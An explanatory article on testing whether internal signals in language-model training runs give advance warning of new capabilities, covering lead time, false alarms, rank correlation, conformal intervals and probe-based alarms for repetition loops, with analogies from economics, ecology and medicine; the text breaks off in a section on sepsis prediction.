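# Do early internal signals predict when an AI capability will appear? Nowcasting and forecasting in model evaluation

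## Signals that accompany a capability and signals that come before it

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The weights start out random. At each step of training, an algorithm measures how badly the network predicted each next token in a batch of text, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. A training run is the whole series of steps. Developers save copies of the network during the run, called checkpoints, so that researchers can measure the model as it was at a given step.

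The usual measurements of a model, such as loss and accuracy, are external. Loss is the average error of the model's predictions, and it falls mostly smoothly during training. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a particular test. A capability is a task the model can do to a stated standard, such as 50% accuracy on a fixed test. Programmers specify the learning procedure but not the skills it produces, so developers test for capabilities only after training has produced them, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

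Researchers can also measure a model's internal signals, which are numbers computed from its weights or activations (the intermediate values the network produces while it processes a text) rather than from its answers. Some of these signals change before the model can visibly do a task. Such a change might give advance notice of a capability, or it might only reflect one that is already present or just emerging.

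### What "emergence" has meant

The worry about surprise capabilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on these problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² training operations (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters).

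Some of that suddenness came from how the tests were scored. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that a test without partial credit can make gradual improvement look like a jump, and in 2023 researchers at Stanford made this their main argument. CSET recounts that when they scored three-digit addition digit by digit, the improvement was smooth. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures within single training runs. In either case, evaluators must decide what counts as having a capability before they can date its arrival.

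Each point on the curves of Wei and colleagues is a separate model, plotted by scale, meaning the model's size or the compute used to train it. Capabilities can also be plotted against time within a single training run, measured in steps or in tokens of text processed. The two measures overlap slightly, because training the same network for longer also uses more compute, but a finding about one does not convert into a finding about the other. For example, a team halfway through training a 13-billion-parameter model cannot use the GPT-3 curve to predict the step at which arithmetic will appear.

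A skill can appear suddenly during training without appearing suddenly as models get larger. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) studies induction heads, components that let a model continue a repeated sequence. They form abruptly during training, at a point that depended on how much text the model saw at each step, but not on model size between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. A comparison of finished models across that range would therefore show no jump.

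### Nowcasts, forecasts and lead time

*Nowcasting Guidelines* (Schmid, Wang and Harou, 2019) traces the first definition of nowcasting to the meteorologist Keith Browning, who in 1981 described it as a detailed account of the current weather and the changes expected within a few hours. A working group of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) later set the range at six hours. The cut-off is a convention, and an older WMO table, *Definitions of Meteorological Forecasting Ranges*, sets it at two hours. Medium-range forecasts in the same table run from 72 to 240 hours. Nowcasts and longer-range forecasts differ even more in method than in time range. A typical rainfall nowcast projects the rain already on the radar forward along its track, while a forecast for next week has to cover storms that have not yet formed.

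Economists borrowed the term "nowcasting" because official statistics are late. The first estimate of US gross domestic product appears about a month after the quarter it describes, and the euro area's takes two to three weeks longer. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) therefore defines nowcasting as predicting the present, the very near future and the very recent past. One of the paper's inputs is industrial output, which is published monthly. It is a coincident indicator, meaning that it moves with GDP, because factory production is part of the activity GDP measures. Building permits are a leading indicator, since a builder normally obtains the permit before the work begins. In October 2026 the leading index of the Conference Board, a US business research group, fell by 0.3%, mostly because of fewer permits, while its coincident index did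 not change, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits* (2026). The fall is weak evidence of a coming slowdown, because it reflects one bad month for permits and the leading index still rose by 0.1% over the six months to October.

Economists have also found nowcasting much easier than forecasting further ahead. Bańbura and colleagues report that GDP growth forecasts clearly beat a naive assumption of constant growth only at very short horizons, mainly for the current quarter.

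Carried over to a training run, a nowcast is an estimate of the present state: whether the capability exists, or is arriving now. A forecast is a statement made in advance about whether or when it will arrive. Telling them apart takes two dates. The event is the first training step at which the capability meets its stated standard and keeps it over several measurements. The alarm is the step at which a monitoring rule, such as "this internal signal has passed 0.10", first triggers. Then

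lead time = step of the event − step of the alarm,

which is positive when the alarm comes first and negative when it comes too late.

The clause about keeping the standard can determine whether an alarm counts as early or late. Suppose the standard is 50% accuracy, and a model scores 31% at step 5,500, 54% at step 6,000, 48% at step 6,500, 57% at step 7,000 and 61% at step 7,500. If a single pass is enough, the event falls at step 6,000, and an alarm at step 6,200 is 200 steps late. If the definition requires two passes in a row, the event moves to step 7,000, and the same alarm is 800 steps early. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) requires two consecutive passes of an absolute threshold. An earlier rule in that project set the threshold at half of each run's own maximum, and it broke when one model produced a freak high score late in training. Such a rule is also a problem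 for anyone hoping to give warnings, because nobody knows a run's maximum until the run is over.

A developer needs advance notice of a dangerous capability to have time to test for it, add safeguards or stop the training run. Even a perfectly accurate nowcast may come too late for these steps.

### The induction circuit

Induction, the copying skill that Aoyama and colleagues tracked, is the best-studied case in which one part of a mechanism can form before the rest. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that induction relies on attention heads, components that draw information from earlier positions in a text to each current position. These heads are arranged in layers, and heads in later layers can use the output of heads in earlier ones.

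Take a meaningless sequence that has begun to repeat: "river seven glass river seven". The right continuation is "glass".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | river | seven | glass | river | seven |
| Added by the previous-token head | (nothing) | river | seven | glass | river |

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, adds the identity of the preceding token to each position. Position 3 therefore encodes both its own token, "glass", and the one before it, "seven". At position 5, the current token is "seven", so the induction head, in the later layer, attends to position 3, which encodes "seven" as its preceding token. The induction head then raises the probability of the token at position 3, so the model predicts "glass".

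This procedure doesn't depend on particular words, so researchers test it on repeated strings of random tokens. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model might predict "sat" because cats often sit, but general knowledge of English doesn't help it predict random tokens. The second head needs the first head's output, so it must be in a later layer. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two or more layers but not in one-layer models.

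*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that induction heads form in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models studied. In the same window, the models get sharply better at using earlier text, and the loss curve shows a small bump. The paper also reports a search for an outside trigger, such as a scheduled change in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), which found none that matched. The induction head is thus a coincident indicator of the copying skill, while the previous-token head is the candidate for a leading indicator.

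### Four states a model can be in

When an internal signal crosses its alarm threshold, the capability may be in any of four states.

| State of the capability | Result of an ordinary test | What the signal is |
|---|---|---|
| Present and visible | Pass | Detection |
| Present but not expressed | Fail, until someone elicits it | Evidence of hidden presence |
| Partly built, with one component in place | Fail | Evidence of partial construction |
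| Absent | Fail | A true prediction if the capability later arrives; a false alarm if it never does |

Three of the four rows have the same or nearly the same middle column, so a rising signal alongside a failed test is not enough to identify the state, let alone to make a forecast.

A signal that only detects a capability can seem to predict it if the test for that capability is strict. Aoyama and colleagues followed several measures of induction through 30 checkpoints per model and found that copying accuracy rose slightly later than the induction head's score. Accuracy counts only the cases where the correct token is the model's first choice. If a model moved that token from 50,257th place, the bottom of its vocabulary, to second, its accuracy would stay at zero. The correct token's average rank changed abruptly at about the same time as the head's score, so most of the apparent lead seems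 to come from the scoring and not from a real delay between the mechanism and its effect. A developer who needs first-choice accuracy can still count those few training steps as lead time.

An internal signal can also look like a forecast when the model already has the capability but tests have missed it. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, where asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at mathematics without any further training. A test that omits this prompt understates what the model can do. CSET concludes more generally that evaluations can show that a capability is present but usually cannot show that it is absent. If an internal signal for mathematical skill rises in March and a research team discovers the right prompt in June, the three-month gap reflects when the team found the prompt, not when the model gained the skill. The signal is valuable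 as a nowcast because it detected in March a capability that the tests had missed, but it did not predict what further training would bring.

Howe found an example of a partly built capability in the public checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. At the checkpoint saved after 1 billion tokens, the previous-token head scored 0.22, more than twice the alarm threshold of 0.10, but the copying skill was missing. The measure of that skill, which compares predictions on repeated random sequences, was −0.14 nats against a required 2 (a nat is a unit of log-probability, and 2 nats correspond to multiplying a token's probability by about 7.4). The skill had appeared by the next checkpoint in the comparison, at 21 billion tokens. The signal clearly came first, but the lead time is uncertain because the skill could have appeared almost anywhere in those 20 billion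 tokens.

Detecting a previous-token head is a nowcast of one part of an induction circuit. It becomes a forecast of the whole circuit when someone adds the claim that the second head will follow. That claim needs separate evidence, because a head that looks one token back has other uses. Howe built an artificial language in which the previous token directly helps to predict the next one, and trained ten models under conditions in which induction could not form. The previous-token head passed the alarm threshold in all ten, so the rule that would have given a correct warning for OLMo-2 gave a false alarm every time. In runs where induction can form, the previous-token head does come first, by a median of 975 steps in Howe's main set.

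Some forecasts are possible before training begins. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts when induction heads form from only the number of sequences per training step and the length of each sequence, both of which a developer chooses in advance. Its estimates correlated with the observed times at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The formula uses no internal signal and gives the same estimate for every run with the same settings. An internal signal therefore has to add information that the settings don't provide, such as which of several otherwise identical runs will form induction heads first, or whether a particular run is developing abnormally.

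## How to test whether a warning comes early enough

Howe's previous-token rule gave a correct warning for OLMo-2 but a false alarm in all ten runs on the artificial language, so one correct warning is weak evidence that a rule works. To test a rule, an evaluator has to apply it unchanged to many training runs, including some in which the capability never appears, and settle the details before seeing the results. The procedure below mostly follows Howe's protocol. Economists, doctors and ecologists test warnings in similar ways and encountered several of the same problems first.

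### Dating the event and the alarm

The criterion for when a capability appears should be an absolute threshold, such as 50% accuracy, that doesn't depend on how well the run eventually does. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) dates a capability from the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy.

Howe stopped using half of the run's own maximum as the threshold after it had failed twice, though it may seem fairer because models differ in how good they get. A single outlying score can move the event a long way. Suppose a model's copying score climbs from 0 to 8 nats early in training, passes 4 at step 6,000 and then stays near 8. An alarm at step 5,000 has a lead of 1,000 steps. Then a single checkpoint at step 60,000 scores 20. Half the maximum is now 10, which the run first passed at step 60,000, so the same alarm's lead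 becomes 55,000 steps. If the criterion also requires two checkpoints in a row above the threshold, the run has no event. The rule also assigns an event to a run that never learns to copy. Such a run might reach a maximum of 0.02 nats, and it will have passed half of that at some point, so it can't count as a negative run.

Even with an absolute criterion, the evaluator has to choose a measure. Billa also dated each capability by the log-probability the model gave to the right answer. That measure crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. At that midpoint, the models typically got between 0% and 15% of answers right. An alarm between the two dates is late by log-probability but early by accuracy, so the evaluator has to pick the measure before looking at any alarms.

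The alarm rule may use only measurements taken up to the current step, and only its first alarm counts. Otherwise, a rule that fired every hundred steps would always have an alarm at the right time. Billa's main signal is RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions a model's activations effectively occupy, and Billa dates it by its lowest point. That date depends on later measurements, because nobody can recognise a lowest point until the values have risen again. A live alarm would therefore come some checkpoints after the date on the chart. The evaluator can date the event afterwards, because that date is used only for scoring.

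Under Howe's protocol, an alarm after the event is credited with no lead, and a run that reaches the event without an alarm counts as a miss. The dates of the alarm and the event can't be more precise than the spacing of the measurements, so a team that tests its model every 500 steps can't tell a lead of 50 steps from no lead.

How early a warning must come depends on what people need to do in response. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* counts an alarm as correct only if the seizure begins between 10 and 40 minutes later. The 10-minute minimum gives the patient time to take precautions. Bank regulators need much longer. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) ask for a signal at least one and a half to two years before a crisis, but no more than about five years before. The best indicator can also depend on how far ahead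 the warning must come. In the published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a measure of how far credit has outgrown GDP performs best at longer horizons, while the share of income spent on servicing debt performs best at shorter ones.

For a training run, the evaluator can convert the warning's lead from steps into time. If each step takes 10 seconds, a lead of 1,000 steps is about 2 hours 47 minutes and a lead of 50 steps is about 8 minutes.

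### Rank correlation ignores lead

Suppose five runs differ only in their seeds, and two internal signals raise alarms on all of them. The figures are invented.

| Event (step) | Alarm from signal A | Lead of A | Alarm from signal B | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,700 | 4,750 | 950 | 5,650 | 50 |
| 6,100 | 5,100 | 1,000 | 6,050 | 50 |
| 6,400 | 5,450 | 950 | 6,350 | 50 |
| 6,900 | 5,900 | 1,000 | 6,850 | 50 |
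| 7,300 | 6,300 | 1,000 | 7,250 | 50 |

Researchers often summarise such a table by Spearman's rank correlation. They replace every alarm and every event by its place in the order, take the difference d between the two places for each run, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of runs. Both signals put all five runs in the right order, so every d is zero and both correlations are exactly 1. (Swapping two neighbouring runs would lower the figure to 0.9.) The median leads are 1,000 steps for A and 50 for B. Adding the same number of steps to every alarm never changes the order, so a signal that fired 300 steps after each event would also have a correlation of 1.

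Howe had planned to compare rules by rank correlation alone, but an internal signal and a training-loss rule tied on that measure even though one warned much earlier than the other. Howe therefore changed the protocol to require both rank correlation and lead, which is how far in advance the warning comes.

Measures of accuracy have the same limitation. A third forecaster always predicts step 6,400. It can issue this forecast before training starts, so its notice is unlimited, but it can't rank the runs because it predicts the same step for all of them, which leaves its rank correlation undefined. Its error averages 480 steps and is at most 900. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues is a forecaster of this kind when all the runs share the same settings.

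Economists make such comparisons by dividing a forecast's mean squared error by that of a simple benchmark (Stock and Watson, 2003, *Forecasting Output and Inflation*). A ratio below 1 means the forecast beat the benchmark. If A's forecast is "1,000 steps after the alarm" and B's is "50 steps after the alarm", their ratios against the constant forecast are 0.003 and 0. B scores slightly better, although its alarm gives only 8 minutes' notice.

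### Runs in which the capability never arrives

It is easy to warn early if false alarms aren't counted. A rule that alarms at step 1 of every run would catch all five events above with a median lead of 6,399 steps. The rule's false alarms would show up only in negative runs, where the capability never appears.

A run can lack a capability for several reasons, and Howe distinguishes them because an alarm means something different in each case. Sometimes the researcher stopped training too soon. Billa's largest model had not learned the hardest multiplication task when training ended at 18,000 steps for lack of computing power, while models of other sizes had needed 43,000 to 56,000 steps. An alarm on that run could well have been right, and counting it as false would penalise a good rule.

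In other runs, the model settles on a wrong solution that keeps it from finding the right one. It might memorise its training examples and never learn the general method, however long it trains. These runs are a demanding test of a warning, because a model heading for the wrong solution can show many of the same signs of progress as a successful one.

Researchers can also build runs in which the capability cannot form, so that any alarm is false. For induction, they can remove all repetition from the training text, so that copying never helps, or train a one-layer model, which cannot form the two-step circuit. But the change that blocks the capability may also remove the training incentive to form the precursor, and then the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the rule works. Howe's artificial language was meant to avoid this problem by making it useful in itself to look one token back.

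Negative runs also help set the alarm threshold. Suppose an evaluator tests four thresholds for an internal signal on 20 negative runs and 20 runs in which the capability appears (these figures are also invented).

| Threshold | False alarms in 20 negative runs | Missed events in 20 other runs | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 0.07 | 3 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
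| 0.20 | 0 | 6 | 300 |

A lower threshold gives a longer lead and more false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, recommends plotting the full curve of events caught against false alarms before relying on any warning signal. Howe instead caps the false-alarm rate at 5%, which allows one false alarm here, so the evaluator would choose 0.10. The cap is useful only with enough negative runs. At one stage Howe's project had only one negative run for setting a threshold, so any rule that gave no warning on that run met the cap. The protocol now requires at least five negative runs both in the set used to choose the rule and in the set used to test it.

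The results in the table make the chosen threshold look somewhat better than it is, because the evaluator picked it for doing well on those same runs. The next step is to fix every part of the rule, including the signal, the threshold and the number of steps expected between alarm and event, and then score it once on new runs. Howe published each fixed rule in a time-stamped record before training the test runs. If the rule fails and the evaluator adjusts it, the adjusted rule has to be tested on another set of new runs. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) similarly fixes thresholds in advance for alarms on text generation.

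### What zero false alarms can prove

Even a perfect record on the negative runs leaves room for a substantial false-alarm rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, work out how much room for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance that a rule stays silent on n independent negative runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

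upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Negative runs, none with a false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Howe's 33 negative runs therefore cannot confirm the protocol's 5% cap on false alarms, even if none of them triggers a warning. Confirming it would take 59 negative runs without a false alarm. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the "rule of three", which approximates the upper limit on the rate by dividing 3 by the number of cases. For 33 runs, that limit is 9.1%.

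A false-alarm rate near 9% can be a serious problem when the capability is rare. Suppose a developer monitors 100 runs, 5 of which will develop the capability, and the rule catches all 5. At a rate of 8.7%, the other 95 runs produce about 8 false alarms, so most of the alarms are false.

The formula also assumes that the negative runs are independent and resemble the runs the developer will apply the rule to. Howe's 33 negative runs include some with altered training text and some with too few layers. If only ten of the 33 resemble a developer's own runs, the relevant limit is 26%.

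### Putting an interval around the date

A forecast such as "the capability will arrive at step 6,000" is more useful with a margin of error. Howe used split-conformal prediction, which needs no theory of how the errors arise. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the method in four steps, which for training runs amount to the following.

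1. Use one set of runs to fit a rule that turns an alarm into a date, such as "the event comes 1,000 steps after the alarm".
2. Apply the rule to a second set, the calibration runs, and record by how many steps each forecast missed, in either direction.
3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage with k calibration runs, take the miss in position 0.9 × (k + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new run, extend the interval by that many steps on each side of the forecast date.

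Suppose nine calibration runs give misses of 20, 40, 50, 70, 90, 110, 130, 160 and 210 steps. The position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the margin is the ninth-smallest miss, 210 steps. If the alarm in a new run goes off at step 5,000, the forecast is step 6,000 and the interval is 5,790 to 6,210.

If nothing sets the new run apart from the nine old ones, its miss is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. Otherwise, it is no more than 210, the largest of the old misses, and the interval contains the event. This reasoning requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Runs that differ only in seed are exchangeable, but a new run with a different learning rate may not be, and then the nine in ten guarantee no longer holds.

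The 90% is also an average over runs, so an interval could cover nearly every typical run and still miss most of the unusually slow ones, which a developer may most want to know about.

Small calibration sets cause trouble here too. With eight runs, the position is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight misses, so the margin is infinite. With 15 runs, the number Howe used, the method picks the largest of the 15 misses, so one odd run sets the width of every later interval.

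Coverage alone doesn't show that a forecast is useful, because an interval spanning all of training covers every event. Similarly, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set listing every possible answer is guaranteed to include the right one. Under the conformal method, a bad forecasting rule still gets its coverage, but its intervals are wider. In the five-run example, the constant forecast misses by up to 900 steps, so its interval is 1,800 steps wide. Signal A misses by at most 50 steps, so its interval is 100 steps wide. Signal B never misses, so its interval is a single step, but its forecast arrives only 50 steps before the event, which is why a full report needs to give lead time as well as coverage and width.

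An evaluator should also measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the event, on new runs. Even if ten intervals out of ten contain the event, the true coverage could be as low as 74%, by the same arithmetic as in the previous section.

### Studying only the systems that changed

A natural way to look for warning signals is to start from cases in which the change is known to have happened. Ecologists did this with lakes, fisheries and past climates. They searched the records from before a collapse, looking especially for fluctuations that grew larger (rising variance) and measurements that became more like the ones before them (rising autocorrelation). In theory, both should appear as a system loses its ability to recover from small shocks.

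*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that testing warning signals only on cases that ended in collapse can make them look reliable when they aren't. The study simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size, and kept all conditions constant so that no decline was under way for a signal to detect. In 266 simulations the population collapsed anyway, by chance. Many of these showed the warning signals, rising variance and autocorrelation, before the collapse, a far higher share than among all the simulations.

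How often a signal precedes a capability is different from how often the capability follows the signal. Confusing the two is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy. In a well-known Californian criminal case of 1968, the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent, even though several people in a large city may match. Suppose a signal rose in all 20 training runs that developed a capability, and also in 60 of 80 runs that didn't. Although the signal preceded the capability every time, only 25% of the runs in which it rose (20 of 80) developed the capability.

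The ecologist John Drake replied that rising variance and autocorrelation might still be a useful signal, since they did appear before the populations in question collapsed. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings answered with a second simulation, of a quantity that always returns to one stable value and has no other state to collapse into. They picked out the cases in which it had wandered unusually far by chance and found the same pattern. The pattern accompanies any large chance excursion, whether or not a collapse follows. Such excursions are also fast once they begin, which would leave little time to act.

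Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments in which the researcher keeps every result. Training runs suit this well, at least for small models, because a team can repeat a run with new seeds and include the failures.

Later work on real lakes shows why warning methods also need testing on cases where no transition followed. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested warning methods on 44 series of plankton measurements that led up to an abrupt transition and 242 that did not. Most methods did no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model recognised about 90% of the transitions, which would have looked excellent if the study had included only transitions. But it was right about only 20% of the other series with monthly data and 6% with yearly data, because it raised the alarm for most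 series, whether or not a transition followed. Adding randomly chosen cases without a transition may not be enough to test a method, since Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals and never undergo a transition.

### Why coming first is not enough

Many studies of training report only that an internal change preceded a capability. Billa defines a "precursor rate" as the share of cases in which the signal's transition comes before the model acquires the task. RankMe's precursor rate is 100% for addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. But RankMe reaches its minimum within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task and model size, and these three tasks generally take thousands of steps to learn. The learning rate in these runs also stopped rising at step 1,000, and using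 that step as the signal would give a precursor rate near 100% too.

The other results in the paper fit this reading. Among tasks of similar difficulty, RankMe does not predict which the model will learn first. The model also learned the task in all but two of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model, and one of those two was the run that stopped too soon, so there were almost no cases in which a false alarm could have occurred. The finding is evidence about the order of events inside a network, but it doesn't give a developer a usable alarm.

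If alarms are frequent, some will also come before the event by luck. The epilepsy study therefore compares its method with a random predictor. The chance that this predictor raises an alarm in the right window is about 1 − e^(−FT), where F is the number of false alarms per hour and T is the length of the window in hours. With one false alarm an hour and a 30-minute window, the random predictor would seem to predict 39% of seizures.

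Granger causality tests, which are common in economics, check whether past values of one series improve the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. This rules out some false leads, such as a signal that merely follows the trend of the thing it should predict. But a significant result doesn't guarantee a useful warning. The usual test covers predictions only one period ahead, so signal B could pass it if the measurements were 50 steps apart. It also fits the relationship on all the data, including the period the forecast is supposed to predict.

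Stock and Watson tested up to 43 indicators from each of seven rich economies, using data from 1959 to 1999. They made each forecast using only earlier data, so a forecast for the first quarter of 1990 could use nothing after the end of 1989. They found that a significant Granger statistic gave little or no information about whether an indicator had predicted reliably. Indicators that worked well in one period often failed in the next.

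For example, studies fitted to the full record found that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates gave advance notice of the 1990 US recession, but their estimates had used data from that recession. The forecasts economists published beforehand were mixed. One, based on the gap, predicted an imminent recession, while another expected growth to slow but stay above zero.

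## Alarms on failures whose starting point is known

Few studies of training have enough dated events to separate warnings from late detections. Studies of language models that get stuck repeating themselves partway through an answer do have enough, as do studies of hospital patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No model acquires a capability in either case, so these studies are not evidence on whether internal signals precede capabilities. Researchers can still use them to test the evaluation method, because they know when each failure began and can score alarms raised before that point separately from those raised after it.

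### Repetition loops in generated text

A language model sometimes falls into a loop and repeats a phrase or passage until it reaches its token limit. De Negri and colleagues studied these loops in the open models Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model gave 10 responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts. Between 3% and 9% of the responses in the main test set ended in a loop, with 116 loops for Apertus, 284 for Llama and 315 for Mistral. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the onset of each loop (the first token of its first cycle), and human reviewers checked every loop in the test sets.

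The main monitors in the study are probes, small classifiers that compute a score from the model's activations at each token. The team trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset, so a good probe should react before any repetition appears in the text. "Frozen" probes use the model's activations as they are. "Adapted" probes use activations from a second copy of the model, in which the team retrained some layers along with the probe.

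The study's evaluation protocol, PREWARN, resembles Howe's in that it caps false alarms when setting the threshold, then keeps the threshold fixed on new responses. The cap, called the false-alarm budget, is the share of healthy responses allowed to raise any alarm, here 5%. The researcher then compares each response's first alarm with the onset and separately reports how well the scores classify finished responses, how often a loop raises any alarm, and how often the first alarm comes before the loop.

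### Why a rule based on length scores 0.999

Researchers usually evaluate monitors like these by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The calculation uses one number per response, usually its highest score at any token, so AUROC doesn't measure when the monitor reached that score.

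De Negri and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a rule that uses only the length of the response. It gives a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reaches the 4,096-token limit, and 0 to every other token. Every looping response reaches the limit, so every one scores 1. About 0.2% of Apertus's healthy responses reach it too, and the other 99.8% score 0. The AUROC is therefore

0.998 + 0.002/2 = 0.999.

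The rule never gives a warning. Its alarm comes a median of 3,276 tokens after the loop began, when the response is already over.

Even random scores reach an AUROC of 0.89 on Apertus, because a longer response has more chances to draw a high score. If a looping response has 4,096 tokens and a healthy one has 500, the looping one contains the highest score with probability 4,096/4,596, or 0.89. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in intensive care, where longer stays produce higher maximum scores purely by chance. One remedy they test is to cut each comparison patient's record at the onset time of a randomly chosen sepsis patient, so the two groups are observed for similar periods.

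A further experiment on Apertus shows that a probe's AUROC is a poor guide to when its first alarm will come. The team took a frozen probe with an AUROC of 0.9998 and altered its scores in two ways that left each response's highest score, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. With false alarms capped at 1%, 24% of the original probe's first alarms came before the onset. That share fell to 1% when the team kept only the highest score in each response, and rose to 96% when it shuffled the scores within each response. The shuffled version could not be used as a monitor, because shuffling moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response.

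### How often the probes gave warning

At the 5% budget, the frozen probes detected nearly every loop in all three models, but they usually gave advance warning in only two. (In the paper itself, leads have the opposite sign.)

| Frozen probe, 5% budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Loops that raised any alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| First alarms that came before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
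| The same share for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median lead (tokens) | 172 | 137 | −108 |

The chance level comes from random alarms, which every token has the same small probability of raising, set so that 5% of healthy responses have one. The first random alarm is equally likely to fall anywhere in a response, so the share that comes before the onset depends only on where the loops begin. That share covers only the roughly one in three loops in which a random alarm went off. Random alarms came before the onset in about 8% of all loops on Apertus, 10% on Llama and 6% on Mistral.

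The probes did better than chance in every model. But on Mistral, the frozen probe flagged tokens just before a loop began no more often than earlier tokens, so its occasional warnings don't seem to reflect an approaching loop. Simple rules based on repetition in the text, or on the model's confidence in its next token, gave warning little more often than random alarms, and some did worse. Repetition and confidence rise clearly only once the text has begun to repeat.

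The leads also depend heavily on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The median leads of the frozen probes, in tokens, were:

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −38 | −250 | −300 |
| 5% | 172 | 137 | −108 |
| 10% | 253 | 368 | −57 |

With a 1% false-alarm budget, the typical alarm was late in every model. But a 5% budget allows many false alarms when the failure is rare. Of 1,000 Apertus responses, about 32 would loop, and the probe would warn of about 21 of them. At the false-alarm rate measured on the test set, it would also flag about 54 healthy responses.

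Some of the probes' apparent ability to predict loops may come from tracking how many tokens the model has produced. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes flag healthy responses more often the longer those responses run.

The probes also gave less advance warning on new kinds of prompt. On competitive programming and medical questions, which the team had kept out of training, the frozen probes still detected nearly every loop, but the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, and the median alarm was late in all three models. The Mistral figure is below the 20% that random alarms achieved on the same prompts. False alarms also fell below 1%, so the fixed thresholds were stricter than intended for these prompts, and lower thresholds might restore some of the early warnings.

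On average, the adapted probes lost less performance on new prompts, but results differed greatly between subjects. One adapted probe on Llama raised its first alarm before the onset in 95% of loops on programming prompts and 2% of loops on medical prompts.

### How the choice of onset changes the lead

All these leads depend on the onset the researcher chooses, just as a capability's lead time depends on the date an evaluator gives for its arrival. The team put the onset at the start of the first cycle, before a reader could see any repetition. If they had dated each loop from its second cycle, every lead would be one cycle longer.

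Disagreements about the onset also changed the leads in the real data. On Apertus, human reviewers moved some of Claude's onset labels by several hundred tokens. For the new kinds of prompt, the same alarms from the frozen probe came a median of 68 tokens before the onset with Claude's labels, but 33 tokens after it with the reviewers' labels. This comparison rests on only about 25 loops.

### Sepsis predictions before treatment begins

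The onset of sepsis is harder to date in hospital records because doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that computes a risk score from a patient's electronic record every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria.

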